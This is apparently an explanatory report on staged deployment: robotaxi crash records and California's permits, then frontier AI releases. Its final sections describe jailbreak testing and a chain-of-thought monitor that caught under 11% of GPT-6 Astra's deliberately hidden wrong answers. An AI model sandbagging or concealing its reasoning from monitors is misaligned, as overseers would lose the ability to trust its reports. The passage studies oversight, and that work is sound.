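The Cybercab also makes it harder to return to an earlier stage of deployment, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla can put a driver back behind the wheel of its other robotaxis, which are modified Model Y cars. In a Cybercab, an employee could presumably stop the vehicle but not steer it normally.

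When a Tesla robotaxi without a monitor gets stuck, a remote operator can take control. Tesla's claim of a million unsupervised miles therefore doesn't mean that the software handled every situation by itself. Other companies' remote staff typically advise the software and don't drive, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

### What the federal crash files contain

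Manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance to the federal regulator, NHTSA, as set out in its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*. Until May 2026 the public could learn little from Tesla's robotaxi reports, because the company had asked NHTSA to withhold parts of them as confidential business information. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes an audit, opened in August 2025, of whether Tesla was submitting its crash reports on time.

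Many of the incidents were trivial. Platform Aeronaut's copy of one file, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a robotaxi whose tyre touched a kerb at 2 miles per hour as it reversed into a parking space. Platform Aeronaut's copy of another file describes a robotaxi that made contact at 4 miles per hour while squeezing between a parked tow truck and a car. In some cases the robotaxi was standing still. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* describes a pickup truck hitting one from behind.

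Remote operators caused some of the other crashes. Engadget reports that in July 2025 an operator took over after a monitor asked for help, then drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour.

Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the federal files between July 2025 and September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. A remote operator was driving in five of the 43, and in four of those the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no crash with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports from Tesla's competitors Waymo and Zoox.

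The newsletter argues that Tesla's robotaxis are becoming less safe because crashes of cars without a monitor rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the cars were also driving much further. The table combines Motorhead's crash counts with Tesla's figure of 380,000 miles in late July and the newsletter's estimate of nearly 2 million by the end of September.

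| Period in 2026 | Miles without a monitor | Reported crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January to July | about 380,000 | 9 | about 42,000 |
| August and September | about 1.6 million | 15 | about 107,000 |

On these figures, the crash rate fell by more than half. Some of the improvement could be chance, since the counts are small, and the result depends on mileage that outsiders can't check. But the figures contradict the claim that the robotaxis' record got worse.

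The Cybercab's record is still too short to judge. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) cites eight crashes in the first two months of service. Without the number of miles the Cybercabs drove, it isn't possible to calculate a crash rate.

### Why crashes per mile are hard to compare

Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, compares the crash rate in the service's first months with that of human drivers. Between July and November 2025, the robotaxis had nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles. Human drivers average one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. On those numbers, the robotaxis crashed about four to nine times as often as human drivers.

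The comparison is unfair to Tesla in at least two ways. Few people would tell the police that they had touched a kerb at walking pace, so even the adjusted human figure probably leaves out many incidents of the kind in Tesla's files. The human average also covers motorways and country roads, whereas robotaxis mostly drive in cities, where minor collisions are more common.

The two figures may also count collisions differently. If two people each drive 500,000 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in a million miles of traffic, but each driver has had a crash after 500,000 miles. If the human average counts crashes and the robotaxi figure counts the cars involved, ordinary drivers will seem up to twice as safe as they should.

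Another difference in Tesla's favour is that all the robotaxis in Jacobs's comparison had monitors, who may have prevented other crashes. The software alone could have crashed more often than once every 55,000 miles, but the files don't show how much more often.

A fairer comparison would use crashes that both people and companies report reliably, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag, on similar streets and at similar times of day. But such crashes are rare. At RAND's rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles (section 1), ordinary driving would produce one or two injuries in 2 million miles. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the robotaxis without monitors.

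That may be the case described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A robotaxi drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two passengers said they had sought medical care. The federal record lists this as a minor injury with hospitalisation. One such incident can't show whether the robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Two million miles is also too short a distance to compare death rates, because RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive more than 100 times as far without a death.

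### Tesla's case and its critics'

Tesla's case rests partly on the size of its customer fleet, which gives its engineers far more examples of unusual events than a few hundred test cars could. The company also moved in stages, from shadow mode to supervised driving, then to robotaxis with monitors and a few without. Most of the publicly described incidents happened at low speed or were minor, and the crash rate without a monitor appears to have fallen as mileage grew.

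Critics object that Tesla asks the public to trust results it hasn't published. James notes that the company has released neither detailed safety data nor a breakdown of its unmonitored miles by city. Critics were already calling for outside checks in 2019, when David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA who was working at Consumer Reports, told Axios that companies should prove the safety benefits before using people as "human guinea pigs".

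Figures from a regulator need checking too. In January 2017 NHTSA published a favourable claim about how often airbags went off in Teslas with Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) disputed the claim.

Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, offering three video links as evidence. NHTSA opened a review the following month to decide whether to grant the petition. The allegation is unproven and involves no crash.

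The critics' case that Tesla discloses too little is stronger than their case that its robotaxis are dangerous. The public record doesn't show whether the robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Tesla could make that question much easier to answer by publishing its monthly miles in each city and a record of every time a monitor or remote operator had to take over.

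## Cruise and Waymo under California's staged permits

California requires a company to apply for a permit at each stage and can withdraw its permission, whereas Tesla could decide for itself when to remove the monitors from its robotaxis in Texas and Florida. Cruise and Waymo both reached the stage of selling rides in San Francisco in cars with nobody at the wheel. Cruise, which General Motors owned, lost its driverless permits in October 2023, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, leads the American robotaxi business. In November 2026 the state ordered it off the freeways.

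### Three permits for driving

The state's DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises. The full texts are California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A company that wants to run ordinary cars without drivers has to go through these stages in order:

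| Permit | Who is at the wheel | Test miles needed to move on | May the company charge passengers? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | 50,000 | No |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 | No |
| Deployment | Nobody | 25,000 for each wider permit | Yes, with a separate passenger permit |

A company's test miles must cover the whole operating domain. Makers of heavy lorries need 500,000 miles at each testing stage, and makers of slow shuttles need 10,000. The test driver must work for the company and be able to take over immediately.

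The company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. The DMV judges the argument and may bring in outside experts. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". The federal regulator invites companies to publish a safety assessment but doesn't require or approve one.

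A company with a deployment permit needs fresh approval before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher;
- a new area;
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather;
- a new vehicle model;
- different days or hours.

Six of these widen or alter the operating domain or the vehicle, and only the level of automation concerns autonomy in the sense of section 1. Routine software updates aren't on the list, so a company can replace the software it tested for the permit without driving the test miles again, as long as the new version stays within the same limits. Requiring 25,000 miles for every update would delay safety fixes, but without that requirement the DMV has to trust the company to check that the old test record still applies.

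### How little 100,000 miles can prove

The two testing stages add up to 100,000 miles. At the rate RAND used (section 1), human drivers have one reported injury per 1.3 million miles, which is 13 times the testing distance. A system ten times as dangerous as the average driver would still have a 46% chance of completing the 100,000 miles without injuring anyone.

The 100,000-mile minimum keeps out companies that have barely tested their cars, and it gives engineers time to find common faults. The rules set no maximum number of crashes or takeovers. The company has to report its collisions, hard braking and breakdowns, and the DMV decides whether they are acceptable. California therefore has a numerical gate, as described in section 1, only for distance. Relying on judgement for safety is probably unavoidable at this scale of testing, because a limit on injuries would mean almost nothing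 over 100,000 miles.

### The separate permit for passengers

The DMV decides whether the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousine services, decides whether they may carry passengers. The CPUC's pilot permits let a company give free rides, with or without a driver in the car, and its deployment permits let the company charge for rides. Covington notes that the 2026 rules left the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

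The two approvals can arrive months apart. In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo operate in the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California, but Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported. For an earlier expansion, Waymo sent the CPUC the DMV's approval, a map of the area and a revised passenger safety plan. That plan covers matters that miles on the road only partly show, such as how a passenger gets help when there is no driver.

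### How the state can move a company back

The rules in force in 2024, California Code of Regulations' *Section 228.20*, let the DMV suspend or revoke a deployment permit. The 2026 rules add less severe options. The DMV can cut the number of cars, shrink the area they operate in, ban them from a type of road, shorten their hours or require a test driver in the car again. It can do so after 30 days' notice if it finds an unreasonable risk, or if the company has supplied incorrect or misleading information or ignored a request for information.

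The DMV can also impose a restriction at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can be finished. The company can demand a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force until then. To have it lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has corrected the problem.

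Emergency officials can act even faster by sending a company a message that marks off an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can send its maker a notice, which the maker must answer within 72 hours.

### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

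The DMV had fewer formal options with Cruise. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

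Pulling over is sensible after most collisions because it clears the lane. Here it was dangerous, but the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and lost track of the woman, so the car pulled over as usual. Test driving was unlikely to uncover this fault because it required two collisions in quick succession and a person under the car.

Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw at that meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full video. The firm said a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud.

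The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test in California with drivers at the wheel. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states too, and it then recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. In 2024 it resumed operations with drivers in a few cities. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash, and in December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

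Cruise could fix its software more easily than it could regain trust. A regulator that relies on a company's own data at every stage can't keep using that data once it suspects the company of leaving things out. Cruise could offer evidence that its new software would keep a car stopped after such a crash, but it had no comparable way to show that its next report would be complete.

### How Waymo opens a new city

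Waymo moved more slowly than Cruise. It began as Google's self-driving project in 2009 and made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015. By 2020 its cars had driven more than 20 million miles, most with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

In a new city, Waymo usually follows this order:

1. Employees map the streets and test the cars with a *specialist*, its name for a safety driver, at the wheel.
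2. Waymo's own employees take rides with nobody at the wheel.
3. Waymo invites selected members of the public, often from a waiting list.
4. Anyone with the app can order a ride.

In San Francisco, Waymo employees began riding without a specialist in March 2022, and the company dropped the waiting list in June 2024. Later cities have taken less time, which is reasonable if the software can already handle most of what it will encounter there. But a new city can differ in weather, road markings and local traffic rules, and Waymo's experience elsewhere is little evidence of how the software will handle those differences.

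While a specialist is at the wheel, the crash record has the same weakness as Tesla's figures for supervised driving, because the specialist may have prevented crashes. Waymo addresses this by replaying these interventions in a simulator. If a specialist brakes because a van pulls out, engineers can rerun the scene without the braking and estimate whether the software would have hit the van. The estimate depends on how realistically the simulated van behaves, but the software's mistake stays in the record.

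Waymo introduced freeway driving separately from city driving. In January 2024, its employees started riding on freeways around Phoenix without a specialist in the car. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and later added Miami and Austin.

Freeways justified more caution than city streets. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour has about 3.4 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 35. A robotaxi that meets a situation it can't handle on a city street can usually stop and wait for help without much danger, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash. The software therefore has to handle an unexpected freeway closure while the car is still moving.

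### Twelve readiness criteria

Waymo has published more about its internal approval process than most competitors. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the methods the company uses to decide whether a system is ready. Waymo researchers Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues later turned these methods into twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025).

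Some of the criteria test how the car drives:

- *Collision avoidance.* Engineers simulate other road users causing a conflict, such as a car running a red light, and compare Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. The software must reach a minimum score for each group of scenarios.
- *Predicted collision risk.* Waymo estimates crashes per million miles at each level of severity, using real and simulated events, and compares the result with human drivers.
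- *Rules of the road.* Engineers turn traffic laws into requirements that they can test. For the most important rules, they estimate how often the car would break them per mile or per encounter.
- *High severity.* Waymo looks for situations likely to cause serious injury, and tracks how often it still discovers new ones.
- *Vulnerable road users.* Staff pull together the results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.
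- *Impeded progress.* Waymo counts improper stops and stranded cars, including those near high-speed roads.

The other six are about whether the company has done its safety work properly: analysing possible component failures, maintaining cyber-security, checking that the system meets its requirements, handling software bugs, tracking unresolved risks, and monitoring after release. The monitoring team can suspend all or part of the service.

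The expert responsible for each method writes a report on the new release. A committee of senior leaders reads the reports and recommends whether to approve the release. A Safety Board then decides. The board also approves the targets, which the company sets before each evaluation begins.

The board can approve the software with limits. It can release the software to part of the fleet first, exclude a condition such as dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. A mileage cap doesn't make the software safer per mile, but it limits how many people a fault can hurt before anyone notices it.

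Waymo usually introduces new criteria in something like shadow mode. It first reports a measure for information, and makes it part of the formal decision only after staff are confident in it.

The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the gates. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a plain-language summary, says the industry has no consensus on how to decide when to deploy. Both points are fair, but Waymo could still publish its own targets and results. The staff who check the safety case also work for Waymo, though they are independent of the staff who developed the methods.

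The criteria also have no fixed order of importance. Favarò and colleagues say a single bad indicator seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although a single event has blocked one before. This flexibility makes sense when several imperfect measures disagree, but it becomes risky if good results on common kinds of crash can offset a bad result on a rare one. The paper doesn't give a rule that would prevent this.

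### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has a far longer driverless record than Tesla, and researchers have analysed it in more detail. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025, with those of human drivers on the same kinds of roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the study's 11 crash types.

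The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, but companies must file the crash reports with the federal regulator. The comparison avoids several of the problems in section 7 because it counts injuries rather than minor scrapes and compares driving on similar roads. It is good evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people than human drivers did on the streets where they operated. It can't show whether they also caused fewer deaths, because it covers less than the 275 million miles that RAND set as the minimum for that.

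Waymo has since claimed larger benefits, with 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company had put many more cars on the road.

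The peer-reviewed study ends ten months before Waymo opened freeways to the public, so it is little help in judging what happened there.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times. In six incidents in Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp, and in seven in the San Francisco area, they drove between cones. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software was failing to recognise the zones or "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", meaning that a car might enter a closed lane to avoid another hazard.

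One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS that his car sped up through a construction zone with police behind it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars by changing their software, without collecting the cars. It resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

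The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times. On 6 November the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. These counts come from a federal recall filing described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

News reports give different dates for the best-known incident, in which three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter dates it to 5 November. The filing's entry for 9 November also involves three cars, so it is probably the same incident, and the date Waymo gave a regulator is more likely to be right. The date matters because on 5 November the cars would have been driving under the old limits, whereas by 9 November the narrower limits had already failed.

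In another incident in early November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a *traffic break*, in which police cars slow all the traffic behind them, and one officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to hold it back.

On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an imminent hazard and banned them from every freeway in California. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department said it acted because the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its markets outside California, where the DMV has no authority.

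On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, over how they handle closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day that the company was still working on a permanent fix. The cars will stay off freeways until it has one.

The DMV may immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. It let Waymo's cars keep running on ordinary streets, where the closed-lane fault was not the issue, and barred them only from freeways. This restriction is more targeted than Cruise's suspension and much less disruptive, since passengers can still get a ride, though a longer one.

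The ban was justified even though none of the 11 entries caused a collision. Construction workers stand close to traffic, often with only cones between them and the cars, and a car at freeway speed can kill several people at once. By November the DMV also knew that Waymo's earlier correction had failed.

Waymo has returned to the first stage on freeways, testing with specialists at the wheel. It is unclear how much of this testing is in California. CBS News says the ban applies to driverless vehicles, while the Los Angeles Times says Waymo can't operate or test on the state's freeways at all. Engadget mentions possible tests with safety drivers outside California.

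### The school-bus fix

Waymo had already reported a fix for its cars passing stopped school buses, but it may not have worked. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases in which a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped bus. In one, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

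Waymo updated its software that month and recalled about 3,000 cars in December. The company said the update made its cars better than human drivers at this task. The school district counted at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* on nearly 3,000 cars to determine whether a recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board is separately investigating a January 2026 incident, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

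Violations after the update don't prove that it did nothing, because the growing fleet met more school buses each month. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers could also be true, since people pass stopped buses too. To test either claim, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met, and how many they passed, before and after the update.

### What a good average can hide

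Waymo's crash record and its freeway failures can both be real, because a fleet can have a low overall injury rate and still pose a high risk in one situation. To use invented figures, suppose a fleet has 80 injury crashes over 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had 400. It then starts using freeways and encounters 1,000 closed lanes. It enters 50 of them and injures someone in five cases. The fleet now has 85 injury crashes, still 79% fewer than human drivers would have had. But if human drivers enter one closed lane in a thousand, construction workers face 50 times as many intrusions from the robotaxis as they would from human drivers.

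The passengers and the other drivers get most of the benefit in this example, while the workers bear the extra risk and can't avoid it by choosing another taxi. A regulator could reasonably accept a new risk if the technology made everyone safer on balance and nobody knew how to remove the danger. Here Waymo could remove it at once by staying off freeways, though rides would be slower.

Freeway closures were also rare enough to have almost no effect on the average. In late 2025, Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. If it was still giving at least that many a year later, 11 entries in 40 days came to fewer than one per 100,000 rides.

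Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so a layout that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next, as the three cars near Burlingame seem to show. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly. The shared software makes these failures easier to reproduce and study, but a single badly placed sign could send a whole line of cars towards the same workers.

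The second recall of 19 November involved an even rarer fault. In May 2026 a Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. Waymo rolled out a correction between mid-September and early November. Even a very large sample of ordinary junctions would be weak evidence of how the car would handle this one, because it had to keep following a signal from an officer it could no longer detect.

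Waymo's criterion for traffic rules already allows for measuring success per encounter, which is the right kind of measure. Before the cars return to freeways, the DMV could ask Waymo how many closures they have met with the new software and how many they would have entered. By the rule of three, 300 different closures without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 100. To show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000, Waymo would need 3,000 closures without an entry.

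Specialists could collect much of this evidence without putting workers at risk, since they can take over as soon as the car heads for the cones. Simulations and staged closures on a test track would add layouts that the cars rarely encounter. Shadow mode would help too, because entering a closed lane is a single, recognisable decision.

The DMV has said it will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, which includes showing that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The agency has not publicly stated how many closures the cars must handle correctly or how many mistakes it would accept.

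## Frontier AI models released to a few users first

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system near the limit of what current systems can do. The same model may draft contracts, write software and look for security flaws. A laboratory can't approve so many uses one at a time, so it mainly controls who may use the model. Its own staff get access first, followed by outside testers, selected organisations, paying customers and sometimes everyone. It may hold back the riskiest abilities for longer. For example, a few vetted customers may get help with breaking into computers while the model refuses such requests from most others.

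AI laboratories, unlike robotaxi companies in California, have mostly set their own conditions for the next stage of release and decided for themselves whether a model meets them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, tried an early form of staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could continue any text a user gave it. In February 2019 it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk.

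OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It wanted time between releases to see how people used each version and whether others could detect machine-written text. Some research partners got the larger versions early.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version already public scored 6.72, so releasing the full version seemed to add little risk. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

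Nine months without visible misuse was weak evidence that there had been none, because people who successfully pass off machine-written text as human don't get noticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. It also couldn't withdraw a version after releasing it, since anyone could download and keep it. By August, two graduates had published their own model of about the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding.

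Laboratories now usually keep their strongest models on servers and let customers send requests to them. The laboratories can then refuse a customer, watch for misuse and withdraw a model, none of which OpenAI could do with GPT-2 once it was public.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, and an attacker with the same model could have found them too. One 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

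Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million of free use. The limited release was meant to test the model and to let these organisations find and repair software flaws before attackers had similar tools.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements. These findings are good evidence that the model helps defenders, although a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it. But they give little evidence of how people would misuse the model, because Anthropic had chosen organisations with little reason to attack anyone. Utah's review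 had the same weakness because it looked at prescription requests from honest patients.

Anthropic said it would release models this capable more widely only after it had developed safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards first on a new version of Claude Opus, a less dangerous model, where a failure would do less harm. That order makes sense, but attackers will probably try harder to defeat the safeguards on a stronger model because they have more to gain. Anthropic didn't specify in the announcement how often the safeguards had to work. It judged both the danger and the safeguards itself, while discussing the model's abilities with American officials.

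Anthropic later released the same technology in two forms. Its Fable models are for general use and have safeguards that block or limit their help in risky areas, while its Mythos models go to vetted users. *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a customer who moves from Fable to Mythos gets permission to do more with the same model.

Access to Mythos was also interrupted once, when Mythos 5, an earlier version, became unavailable, apparently because of American export controls. Anthropic restored access for some American organisations after the government lifted the controls and approved the restoration. This is a rare case of a government deciding who could use a frontier model.

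On 6 October Anthropic reorganised access for security professionals into three tiers, and they now apply for the one that suits their work. The original partners moved into the Specialized Access tier. Mythos 5.2, which came later, is also open to life scientists, who are vetted because the model could help someone make a biological weapon as well as a medicine.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

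OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, asks how dangerous a model's abilities are and then whether the safeguards are strong enough for that level of danger. The highest level is called Critical. A model reaches it in cyber-security if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks that use them;
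- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the main reasons, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests in detail.

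The most direct evidence came from laboratory experiments on widely used software. Experts supervised Astra for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a test copy of a web browser that lacked some of the real product's protections. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of attack-writing, but OpenAI warns that this result may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training.

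Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The category OpenAI chose for Astra was therefore stricter than Irregular's results alone would have required.

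### How Astra reached its users

| Stage | Who had access | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | OpenAI's staff | The model had to pass alignment tests, then had a period of restricted use |
| Outside testing | Irregular, the UK's AI Security Institute and others | Some had only a few days |
| Release on 3 September | A limited set of organisations | Full cyber safeguards |
| The days that followed | Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers | Full cyber safeguards |
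| Advanced cyber work | A small group of testers, then approved defenders | Checks on who they are and what they need |

*Alignment* here means how closely a model follows what its users and developers want. OpenAI tests, for example, whether the model respects a restriction that keeps it from finishing its task.

The stage with selected organisations was very short. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, which promised paying customers access "over the coming days". OpenAI had therefore scheduled the wider release before the selected organisations could report anything. A fault would have delayed that release only if it was obvious within days. OpenAI published no condition that the selected organisations' experience had to meet first.

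OpenAI was much more cautious with Astra's cyber abilities. In one test, Astra by default completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a flaw. Defenders often need such a demonstration to find out whether a flaw is serious, so Astra completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Even for these users, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work.

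This arrangement works only as well as its checks on users, because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its permissions. Individual members must turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra causing damage that nobody had asked for. It tested for misuse with *jailbreaks*, requests written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks about cyber-attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These requests were unusually hard to refuse because attacking software had generated them to defeat earlier models. When Astra doesn't refuse, other programs that check the conversation can still block its answer.

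Training is the main protection against unrequested damage. As a second layer, a monitoring system reads Astra's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. The system can stop a session, but it runs alongside the work, so a harmful action may already have happened before it does.

This layer works less well for Astra than for its predecessor. In one test, OpenAI told each model to give wrong answers on purpose and to hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of these answers from GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% from Astra. The result doesn't show that Astra would do this without being told to, but it makes a clean record under monitoring less reassuring. OpenAI acknowledges that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming.

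OpenAI decided that the safeguards were good enough despite this, mainly because Astra had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests. Staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. The public version of the report leaves out details that could help attackers.

### Why shadow mode fits poorly

The online shop in section 1 could run its system in shadow mode because a clerk made one decision on each claim. Most requests to a general-purpose model have no such decision to compare with. If a user asks for a plan for a conference, two good plans may share almost no sentences, so an agreement rate would not measure how good the model's plan was.

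The test would also end too early, because users never see the shadow model's output and so can't respond to it. If a user reads one plan and asks for changes to its budget, nobody knows what she would have asked after reading a different plan from the shadow model. A similar problem arises when a model works for hours with software tools, because each action changes what it finds at the next step, just as steering changes what a car encounters.

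Another difficulty is that people learn what a model can do and stop asking for what it can't. The requests sent to an old model therefore leave out many things that users will try with a better one, and those uses appear only after release.

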